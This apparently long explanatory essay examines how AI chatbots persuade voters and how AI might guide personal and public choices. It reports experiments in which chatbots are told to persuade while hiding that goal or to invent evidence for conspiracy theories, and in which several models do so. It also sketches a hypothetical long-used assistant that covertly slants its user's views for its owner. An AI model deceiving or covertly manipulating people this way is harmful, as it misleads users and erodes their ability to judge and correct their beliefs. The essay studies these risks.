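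The label in the study, which was published in *PNAS Nexus*, called the AI an expert. That might even have reassured people, so one news agency's headline, *AI warning labels do not work*, was wrong to describe it as a warning. Earlier results were also more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. However, people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so their ratings are a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after.

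Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue, and told all of them that it came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label throughout. The third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which named the side it would take and told it to persuade with facts and hide that goal.

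Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and the instructions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said they had talked to one, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave many readers new information, but it still made no clear difference.

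A better explanation is that knowing a machine wrote an argument gives people little reason to doubt it, since machines write plenty of true things. Seeing the chatbot's instructions gives them a reason to doubt its evidence. A chatbot told to argue for the fuel tax has probably left out the best points against it, and a voter who knows this can discount what she hears and ask what is missing. Participants who saw the instructions seemed to think harder. They reported more counterarguing and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they weren't simply giving up early.

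The experiment also suggests that people miss a lot without help. Everyone knew that a campaign had sent the chatbot, but most apparently didn't work out what this implied until they saw the instructions. It is unclear which detail had the most effect, because the card revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together.

One weakness of disclosure is that the persuader has to make it. A campaign that secretly sponsors a chatbot won't volunteer the chatbot's instructions, and a dishonest one could publish false instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them.

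### What a short warning does

A school or an election office could give everybody a general warning about AI persuasion without the persuader's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

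The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model argued against each participant's opinion, or took a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), though this amounted to only about 2 points on average. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. People may therefore need only a reminder that a chatbot can be partisan, not details about the one they are using.

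The warning may have worked slightly better than these figures suggest. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The model usually argued against people's starting opinions, so some of this shift would have looked like persuasion, and no warning could have reduced it.

We also shouldn't count all of the remaining half as a failure to resist. If a chatbot tells the voter something true and relevant that she hadn't considered, she *should* change her mind a little, even if the chatbot is partisan. A warning that cut the effect to zero would have stopped people from learning anything from the chatbot.

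Ideally, a warning would make people reject bad arguments and keep accepting good ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they call for research on it. Their warning probably didn't make people cynical about AI, since it had no clear effect on their general trust in it, which fell by less than a point. But someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from a particular chatbot. The work had not been peer reviewed when they released it. Participants also read the warning just before a single conversation, and people who read one years earlier may not remember it when a chatbot tries to persuade them.

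### Correcting a false belief

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied recovery as well as persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Over 90% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

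| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Participants also thought that the AI promoting a theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the AI debunking one.

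The researchers then told the misled participants what the AI had done and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the study. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

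These are good results for recovery, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes, admitted the deception, addressed the particular claims the person had heard, and had their full attention. The measurements were taken straight afterwards, so they don't show whether the correction lasted. AI's influence can also fade without a correction. In the study of elite debaters, most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had disappeared ten months later.

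People in the chemtrails case may have just believed whichever AI spoke last. If so, a liar could undo the correction just as easily. Two other results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. In the last experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims by AIs that had argued *against* a conspiracy theory, and people kept their lower belief in the theory. And in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Still, the averages show that people were easy to mislead.

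### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, telling the model to use accurate claims cut its effect by roughly two-thirds when it argued for a false theory and barely reduced the effect when it argued against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model failed to do so, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard version.

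What remained is more troubling, because the model misled people largely with true statements, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker would find nothing false if a campaign's chatbot told the voter that fuel became cheaper in a country that raised its fuel tax, but didn't mention that the world price of oil halved that year.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points.

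So a capable model may refuse to produce propaganda, but a model that refuses one kind of request may accept another. The research organisation FAR.AI summarises a separate evaluation on its page for the psychologist *Gordon Pennycook*. Claude models refused almost every request to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted almost all. A campaign can choose a model that does what it wants, and voters have no say in that choice.

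### Mercier's case against gullibility

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. He argues that if our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and humans would have evolved to stop listening. Since people do listen, and depend on it, they must have some way of filtering out harmful messages. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, including Mercier, named this set of abilities "epistemic vigilance" in a paper of the same title.

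*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the psychological evidence that people can evaluate what they are told. People check whether a claim fits with what they already believe, assess the arguments for it, and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. In Mercier's view, they more often err by rejecting true information, such as the evidence on vaccines, than by accepting false information.

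Mercier applied this to AI in a February 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, while admitting that he knew little about language models. He said that the internet already holds more articles than anyone can read, so adding thousands more would change little. He said that long conversations with people one trusts do change minds, but he couldn't see how anyone would scale them up.

The campaign texts, which few voters answered, suggest that Mercier was largely right about attention. But chatbots have solved the other problem, the shortage of people to do the talking. Mercier said that a brilliant philosopher would be far more persuasive if he could answer each reader's objections in person, and a chatbot can now do something close to that for millions of people at once.

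The experiments don't show that people ignore evidence, either. Chatbots persuade mainly by giving people relevant claims, and Mercier would expect people to respond to those. But his theory says people check claims against what they already know. A voter who knows nothing about fuel taxes in other countries will accept an invented statistic about them because it doesn't conflict with anything she believes. She could look it up, but few people stop a conversation to do that, and participants in earlier experiments were bad at spotting errors.

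Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, replies to Mercier that people's ability to judge sources is intact but that AI has made the cues they rely on unreliable. People risk their reputations when they make confident claims, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. Developers train language models to produce answers people like, and people like fluent, confident answers, so a model sounds confident whether or not it is right. The model has no reputation at stake on any one claim, and a made-up reference looks just like a real one.

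Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The AI answers that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, which uses up some of its energy. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down. A student who knows enough physics could work that out, but she may not bother because the answer sounds technical. Kubsch's paper is theoretical, and he says that nobody has yet measured this kind of vigilance when an AI is confidently wrong.

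Some philosophers doubt that vigilance is the main feature of human belief. The paper *Belief* calls people remarkably gullible, though still able to reject claims that are implausible or come from a dubious source. For AI persuasion, this differs from Mercier's view less than it might seem, because on either view people are likely to believe a plausible falsehood from a source that seems trustworthy.

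Of Costello and colleagues' results, one gives Mercier the most support. They asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it, even though private belief had risen a great deal. People seem to be more careful when their reputation is at stake. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a false belief may spread less easily from person to person than from a chatbot to a person.

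### Alone and with help

In all of these experiments, help came from outside the conversation. Researchers wrote the warning, revealed the instructions and arranged the correction. A person who talks to a campaign's chatbot alone does not get this help.

But people depend on others for protection in much of life. Nobody can taste lead in tap water, and we don't call people helpless for relying on inspectors to test for it. They would be helpless if nobody tested the water, or if the water company had bribed the inspectors.

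Kubsch makes a similar distinction between scientists and the public. A physicist can use AI to finish a calculation in two weeks instead of several months, and if he misses a mistake, a journal's reviewers may catch it. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to install solar panels has no reviewers, so she alone bears the consequences of a wrong answer. She usually can't check everything herself, but she can take the answer to somebody who knows more. Kubsch also expects people with less knowledge and schooling to be worse at spotting errors, so those who most need outside help may be the least likely to get it.

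The voter with the fuel-tax chatbot is somewhere between the two. She can't check forty claims in ten minutes, but the opposing campaign can check them, and so can a reporter who gets hold of a conversation. One person's discovery can protect thousands of others if the news reaches them before they vote. Premise 2 is therefore close to true of an isolated person in a fast conversation, at least when it comes to noticing manipulation, but it is false of a public that still has rival campaigns, a free press and friends who argue.

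### How people could become helpless

Those protections could also disappear. Suppose in 2035 the voter has used the same AI assistant for nine years. It summarises the news for her and has a record of which arguments have persuaded her before. The company that owns it decides to support the fuel tax, so the assistant starts mentioning true facts that favour the tax whenever she is likely to be receptive. Nobody else sees these conversations. When she wants a second opinion, she consults a search engine and a news digest that run on the same model.

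She would have trouble noticing the manipulation, because nothing the assistant tells her is false. She might not resist it, because people don't usually apply warnings about chatbots to one they have relied on for years. And she might not recover, because every correction would have to come through the system that misled her. This possibility is much more serious than a campaign's text messages, and the experiments address some parts of it more than others.

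Researchers have tested the effect of more capable systems more than any other part of this scenario. Newer and larger models have generally been more persuasive, but disclosing the instructions still halved the effect of GPT-5.6, a recent model. In the podcast interview, Mercier agreed that persuasiveness would probably level off not far above that of the most persuasive humans. AI has already beaten elite debaters by 4 or 5 points, which is consistent with his guess, but experiments on today's models can't show how persuasive models will be in 2035.

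There is less evidence on long relationships. Kalla's covert chatbot had almost no effect over eight weeks, but a research chatbot is very different from an assistant that manages someone's life for nine years. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. A long relationship could plausibly increase both trust and experience, and we can't tell from these correlations which would have the larger effect.

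Outsiders can't correct what an AI tells people in private conversations if they can't see it. Costello and colleagues could arrange corrections because they ran the conversations themselves and knew whom the AI had misled and what it had told them. With a commercial assistant, the owner has the transcripts. Outsiders can recruit volunteers and compare the answers they get, as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT. That could expose a slant that affects most users, but it would probably miss one that appeared only in conversations with a few thousand undecided voters.

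None of these experiments cut people off from independent sources, for ethical reasons. The closest real cases are authoritarian states. Mercier thinks the Russian government has been more successful at stopping foreign media from changing its citizens' minds about the invasion of Ukraine than at brainwashing them. He also agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that people who can no longer tell real videos from fakes may stop changing their minds. They would be harder to manipulate, but also unable to recover from false beliefs they already had.

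Mercier is optimistic because people have long coped with faked photographs. They still believe a picture in the *New York Times* because the newspaper would suffer if the picture turned out to be fake. This argument is good as long as such newspapers survive and people read them directly. It fails if most people see only an AI assistant's summary, since they would then have to trust the assistant to report accurately what the newspaper said.

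Losing independent sources would therefore do more damage than the other three changes. Someone who has had a private conversation with a brilliant, familiar and dishonest assistant can still recover if she reads a good newspaper or talks to a neighbour who has read one. Whether she can do that depends more on who owns the sources she reads and whether enough people still pay for reporting than on how persuasive AI becomes.

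## What would it mean to let AI guide human choices?

The company in the fuel-tax example offered the voter an assistant that would either tell her how to vote or fill in her ballot for her to sign. Both are AI guidance, but she could easily ignore the advice, while the filled-in ballot would leave her nothing to do but sign. Premises 4 and 5, that an AI guide would choose better than people do and that people can get a trustworthy one, are much easier to accept for advice than for a filled-in ballot.

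The differences are easier to see with a pension than with a vote because a person can hand over pension decisions a little at a time. Suppose the voter starts a new job and has to decide how much of her pay to save and which of 400 funds to put it in. The table lists five forms that guidance could take, roughly in order of how much of the decision they leave to her.

| Form of guidance | What the AI system does | What she can still do |
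|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Answers her questions about the funds | Choose any fund, or not ask at all |
| Filtering | Shows her 3 of the 400 funds | Choose among the 3 |
| Personalised default | Enrols her in the fund it predicts will suit her | Refuse it and choose another |
| Delegation | Picks funds and moves her money without asking | Dismiss the system |
| Binding public decision | Sets what everyone of her age and income must save | Campaign to change the rule |

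The order is only approximate. She can refuse a default fund that she dislikes, but she can't choose one that a filter kept her from hearing about. A strict filter may therefore leave her less choice than a default that comes with a full list of funds. Advice leaves the whole decision to her, but she may always follow it without judging the reasons. In that case, which is called deference, the adviser in effect decides.

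### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor physical and environmental conditions that affect people's moral decisions, point out their biases and recommend a course of action. For example, it might tell the voter that she is choosing a fund while exhausted, or that she seems to be rejecting one because its manager has a foreign name. Savulescu and Maslen argued that, because the system would fit its advice to each person's values, it would preserve moral disagreement and make people more autonomous.

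Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) develop the idea in more detail in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from three human failings. People lack the time and information to choose well, they misapply their own principles because of bias, and they don't always do what they have decided is right. For example, someone who cares about hens may still buy the wrong eggs because she relies on the picture on the box.

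The user would tell the advisor her principles, or answer questions about what she thinks is right in various situations so that it could infer them. The advisor would then gather the facts and could rank her options by how well each fits those principles. If she objected to factory farming, it could check what all 400 funds invest in, which she would never have time to do. Its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, choose this fund."

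The advisor would mostly apply the user's own values, but a panel of moral experts would set limits that she couldn't change, such as never recommending killing or stealing. People who were unsure how to apply their principles could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had programmed. Users could always ignore the advice, which Giubilini and Savulescu expect would sometimes be unwelcome. A user who claims to be a strict utilitarian, committed to doing the most good for everyone, might learn that she should give away half her income. She might give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian, and either way she would understand her values better.

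Consistency is less useful when principles conflict, however. If the advisor strictly applied the voter's objection to factory farming, it might exclude every fund that owns shares in a supermarket, which could be nearly all funds. She would then have to say how much money she would give up to avoid such funds. She may have no settled answer until the advisor asks, and the way it asks could influence what she says.

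Giubilini and Savulescu also want the advisor to suggest values beyond those users already have and help people develop their moral views, ideally acting as an advisor "and perhaps even persuader". Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, goes further. He thinks Savulescu and Maslen's proposal is too weak to guide what people do, and prefers software that tries to persuade users with arguments from moral theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. These might be good arguments, but whoever programs such a system would influence its users' values, as the campaign behind the fuel-tax chatbot does.

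### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, proposes that the law should authorise or require "choice engines". A person tells the engine something about herself and what she wants, such as a laptop that weighs under three pounds and costs less than $1,200. The engine then recommends one or more options.

Sunstein wants AI mainly because the same measure affects people differently. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can lead people with good self-control to drink less but have much less effect on the people who need help. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. A measure can therefore improve the average diet and still leave people worse off overall. A choice engine could direct help to the people who would benefit and leave others alone. It could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate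 costs and benefits, by pointing out, for example, that a car that costs $800 more today would save $8,000 over ten years.

Many American employers already use something similar for pensions. They automatically enrol each employee in a plan, often a diversified index fund, and let people switch. According to Sunstein, an AI-powered version could be more or less paternalistic:

- The least paternalistic engine would just offer a menu of suitable plans.
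- A moderate one would discourage high-fee plans by requiring extra clicks or asking "are you sure?"
- The most paternalistic would forbid every plan except the one it judged best.

A law in favour of choice engines would therefore mean little unless it specified which kind. The strictest kind would overrule the voter completely, but Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things. He is more willing to restrict that freedom when people harm others, and suggests that engines might require consumers to take such harm into account.

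The values guiding the choice are also less clearly hers than with the moral advisor. The engine is meant to promote her well-being, which may differ from what she would choose, since people can misjudge a plan's risks. An employer, a pension company or a regulator would have to define her well-being. Sunstein warns that some engines might be "fiendish", for example by enrolling workers in plans whose high fees benefit the provider, and he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

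He tested the idea by asking ChatGPT which large dog breed would suit a suburban house. He knows a lot about dogs, and he thought the answer was excellent. The voter knows little about pensions, so she would find it much harder to judge an answer about them, but she is the person who most needs one.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines are compatible with the liberalism of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. Both valued freedom of choice partly because they thought people usually know their own situation best. According to *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, Sunstein argues that AI could know better than a person what information she lacks, how she is biased and what she will want next year. The engine could use this knowledge to guide her while leaving her free to refuse.

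According to the essay, the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works well. This worry is reasonable, because people would soon abandon an engine that gave them bad pensions, but after twenty years of good recommendations, hardly anyone would bother to refuse one, even though they could.

### Software that votes

César Hidalgo, who studies collective decisions, has proposed something closer to full delegation. His *Augmented Democracy* starts from the problem that people have too little time and attention to take part in many public decisions. For example, when Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million of public investment, only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

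He suggests giving each citizen a "digital twin", software that predicts how she would vote on every bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires and, if she agreed, from her reading and shopping habits. She could correct its predictions, withdraw her data, and choose its algorithm from an open market.

The twin is supposed to apply her values, and in theory she could always overrule it. But to notice its mistakes, she would have to study hundreds of bills a year, and she has a twin because she lacks the time for that. She might check the bill on pensions and leave the rest to the twin.

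Hidalgo compares his proposal to a dial. If every twin copied the vote of its user's elected representative, the result would be today's democracy, in which citizens already delegate nearly all their political decisions. However, a representative votes in public and has to defend her record at the next election, whereas only its user would see each twin's votes.

He proposes unofficial experiments with non-binding results, not a replacement for parliaments, and when he described the idea he thought the technology was not ready. Since then, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo have tested part of it in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on people's opinions about some of the policies, then had the models predict opinions that were not in the training data. They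 report that the models predicted these opinions more accurately than a rule that assumes people support everything their candidate proposes.

That is a low standard, because many voters dislike parts of their own candidate's programme. The test also measures whether software can predict people's opinions, and an accurate twin would reproduce any opinions that came from propaganda. It would not predict what the voter might think after a month of public debate about the pension age.

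### Choices without a right answer

These proposals work best when one option fits a person's values better than the others. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to argue that many important choices have no such option.

His example is a person who must choose between life as a musician and life as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting more security, and she can't say that either is better overall. The two aren't equally good either. If they were, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting better, and it may not. Chang calls options "on a par" when neither is better and they aren't equal. Kozlovski thinks a person can settle such a choice only by committing herself to one kind of life, and that if AI decided for her, she would lose this power to shape who she is.

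A pension involves both kinds of choice. Software can find out which of two otherwise identical funds charges less, but there may be no right answer to how much comfort the voter should give up at 35 to have more at 75. Kozlovski also points out that importance doesn't determine which decisions people may delegate, since they already let software trade shares.

His argument is stronger against delegation than against advice. If an AI adviser suggests saving 12% of her pay, and she thinks it over and arranges her life around it, the commitment is hers, just as people can make a career their own even if a teacher suggested it. But if the system sets the rate and she never considers it, she hasn't made a commitment.

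*AI Moral Enhancement* makes a related objection to proposals that treat AI as an oracle with the right answer to every moral problem. It argues that these proposals assume people already know many things they are still working out.

### The case for accepting guidance

The strongest argument for AI guidance is that people who refuse it are still influenced by others. The voter's employer has to list the 400 funds in some order and set a default for employees who never return the form. Fund companies advertise, and feed algorithms promote whatever holds attention. If the voter turns down an AI adviser that works for her, people who may profit from her choice will still influence it.

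She already relies on other people's judgement, too, when she trusts her doctor or reads reviews before buying a washing machine. Giubilini and Savulescu add that people facing a moral decision often ask themselves what somebody they admire would do. Rich people have long paid for financial advice, and AI could make something similar available to nearly everyone, since the sales trial described earlier suggests that AI advisers would cost far less than human ones. An AI adviser can also explain compound interest to her at any hour, as many times as she needs, and designers can make it apply the same rule to her every time.

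Refusing help may leave a person less able to get what she wants. If she picks a fund at random because she has no time to compare 400 of them, she is no more acting on her own values than someone who tells an AI adviser what she cares about and follows its recommendation. Sunstein writes in *Choosing Not to Choose* that many people would rather leave decisions about health or retirement to an institution they trust, and that some might pay a good deal to do so. Making them choose overrides what they want, which can itself be paternalistic. *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's book on the subject, notes that personalised defaults could also free up people's time.

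This is a good case, and it doesn't depend on AI being able to manipulate people. But it supports only help that people want and can refuse, and none of these writers recommends letting software fill in official ballots.

The case for AI guidance is weakest where it compares the biased influences people face now with an ideal guide. People would be choosing among guides sold by companies, some of which may take commission from pension funds. Human financial advisers need licences in many countries, and clients can sue them. Without similar protections, a cheap and patient AI adviser could just be better at selling.

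### Decisions that people cannot follow

A person can dismiss a bad adviser but not a law. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with public decisions of this kind. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
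2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapts the argument from the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by those who know most. Estlund thinks that even if such experts made better decisions, they would have to justify those decisions with reasons that other people can understand.

Danaher gives Amazon's warehouses as an example of how this understanding can disappear. Software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products may sit side by side. The system is efficient and everyone knows its purpose, but workers can't find anything without the software.

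Suppose an algorithm now sets everyone's compulsory pension savings, and it takes 9% of the voter's pay and 6% of her colleague's. The government explains that the aim is to prevent poverty in old age. Danaher thinks this explanation isn't enough, and that the voter must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to the 9%, though she doesn't need to understand every line of code. Trade secrets may prevent that. If the system uses machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, even its programmers may be unable to explain the result.

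Danaher doesn't want to abolish such systems. Algorithms can help tax offices catch evaders, and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. Proposals for AI in medicine appeal to similar benefits. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) suggests building human moral judgements into AI to reduce ignorance, confusion and bias, and uses the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. A patient who doesn't receive a kidney can't opt out of the decision, so she has a particularly strong claim to an explanation.

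One remedy is to have officials review the algorithm's decisions, but an official who can't interpret the calculation has little basis for rejecting the result. If only a few specialists can interpret it, Danaher argues, the public ends up depending on them instead.

Defenders of guidance can reply that people already depend on specialists. Few citizens understand the tax code, for example. Danaher answers that this dependence may be a necessary compromise but isn't worth preserving if people can overcome it. The defenders' reply seems stronger than he allows. Opposition politicians, lawyers and reporters can read the tax code, and they have reasons to publicise its faults. A pension algorithm might likewise be acceptable if rival experts could inspect it and explain its faults to everybody else. This argument would not justify using a model that no expert can interpret.

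In Hidalgo's design, people would keep their own data and choose among competing algorithms, which would make it harder for one company to control everyone's twin. The algorithms might also show people what information led to a suggestion, but the design wouldn't by itself make a complicated algorithm easy to understand.

Danaher also considers giving each person a private AI assistant to interpret the other algorithms, which is close to what the company offers the voter. He doubts this would be enough. Governments and large companies would still have far more data than the voter, and she would depend on whoever built her assistant. She might not understand any more than before. When Danaher was writing, teams of people and computers played the best chess, but top human players could be a disadvantage on these teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. If success requires deferring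 to the assistant, the voter may get better results without having any more part in the decision.

The objection is weaker against advice. The voter may not know how the moral advisor ranked her funds, but it cannot make her buy one. But her freedom to refuse depends on having other options. If every employer used the same choice engine and the law required employers to follow it, she could reject its recommendation only by going without a pension.

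## Would AI judge better than the people it guides?

Premise 4 of the argument is that the guide would choose better than the voter does. How much her ability to refuse the guide matters depends partly on whether that is true. The premise is much more plausible for the factual parts of her decision than for the parts that depend on what to value. If the fuel tax passes, counting cars can show how far it cut traffic, but not whether less traffic is worth the extra cost to people in villages without a bus.

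### Formulas against experts

Psychologists compared human judgement with simple formulas long before chatbots existed. In a typical study, an expert and a formula each used the same facts about a person, such as test scores and medical history, to make a prediction that researchers could later check. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. Four years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues reported in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did much better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so the experts often came close.

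According to Kuncel (2013), experts are good at gathering information but weak at combining it. A doctor may notice that a patient seems frightened, which no questionnaire covers. But she may also weigh the same symptoms differently on Monday and Friday, while an equation weighs them the same way every time. This suggests that a sensible way to plan the voter's pension is for her to supply the facts only she knows, such as how much she hates her job, and for software to do the calculations.

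Bail decisions are a harder case, because mistakes can put people in jail or leave them in danger. Before releasing a defendant to await trial, American judges must predict whether he will return to court or commit a crime in the meantime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. But those estimates came from simulations, and products in actual use can be much worse. American courts have consulted a commercial risk score called COMPAS for more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 undisclosed variables, yet according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

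*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. This is a problem for anyone who favours advice over delegation, because if an AI is much more accurate than a voter on some factual matter, letting her have the last word may make the answer less accurate.

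### Forecasting competitions

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answer in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cup each season in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events, such as whether an American state will restrict new data centres. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

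Many entrants in these cups answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank easier to get. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI system ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring cup, which is about the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

In a stricter contest in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, a margin that could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the AI team benefited from pooling its forecasts.

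In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute was comparing improving AI systems with an old human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

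Another reason for doubt is that the test gives the AI systems the current prediction market price for some questions, which reflects how people are betting on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. An AI can therefore look skilled on these questions by staying close to what human bettors already think.

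Even with these doubts, the best AI systems are probably about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting events a few months away, and therefore much better than most voters. Their accuracy may come more from thoroughness than from insight. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

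The voter, however, needs conditional forecasts of what would happen if the tax passed and what would happen if it failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for it expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters.

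A correct conditional forecast can also mislead her. Suppose governments tend to raise fuel tax when their finances are already in trouble. An AI might correctly predict a weaker economy in countries that raise the tax, although the tax didn't cause the weakness. To study causes directly, researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game and change one decision. They can't do this with a real country. Many effects of a tax also take years to appear, while the Metaculus cup covers only the next four months.

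### What a record of outcomes can hide

All these tests score predictions against a record of what happened, so a faulty record produces a misleading score. A system that predicts reoffending, for example, usually learns from arrests, because nobody has a list of all the crimes people commit. If the police patrol one district more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. A system could then predict arrests perfectly and still exaggerate how dangerous those residents are.

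In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka points out that more data won't necessarily solve this problem, because a widespread injustice will show up in the larger dataset too. She cites evidence that COMPAS more often gave high risk scores to black defendants who did not reoffend, and low scores to white defendants who did. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms, and much of the dispute is about how to define fairness.

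Some outcomes are never recorded. A court learns whether a defendant it released comes back, but not whether a defendant it jailed would have. A judge might jail a man because he muttered in the courtroom about leaving the country. If his remark isn't in the file, an algorithm may treat him like the released defendants who resembled him on paper and came back. Its developers would then count his detention as the judge's mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, but they could not observe what a jailed person would have done. The voter's decision has the same gap, since she will live in a country with the fuel tax or in one without it, and will see only that outcome.

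A system may also be accurate about the wrong thing. Susienka describes lending software designed to protect a bank from bad loans, even if it turns away many people who would have repaid. It may do that job well without fairly judging who is creditworthy. Pension software could select funds with excellent returns for a woman who would have been happier working four days a week and saving less. Developers can improve a system only on what they measure, and returns are easy to measure.

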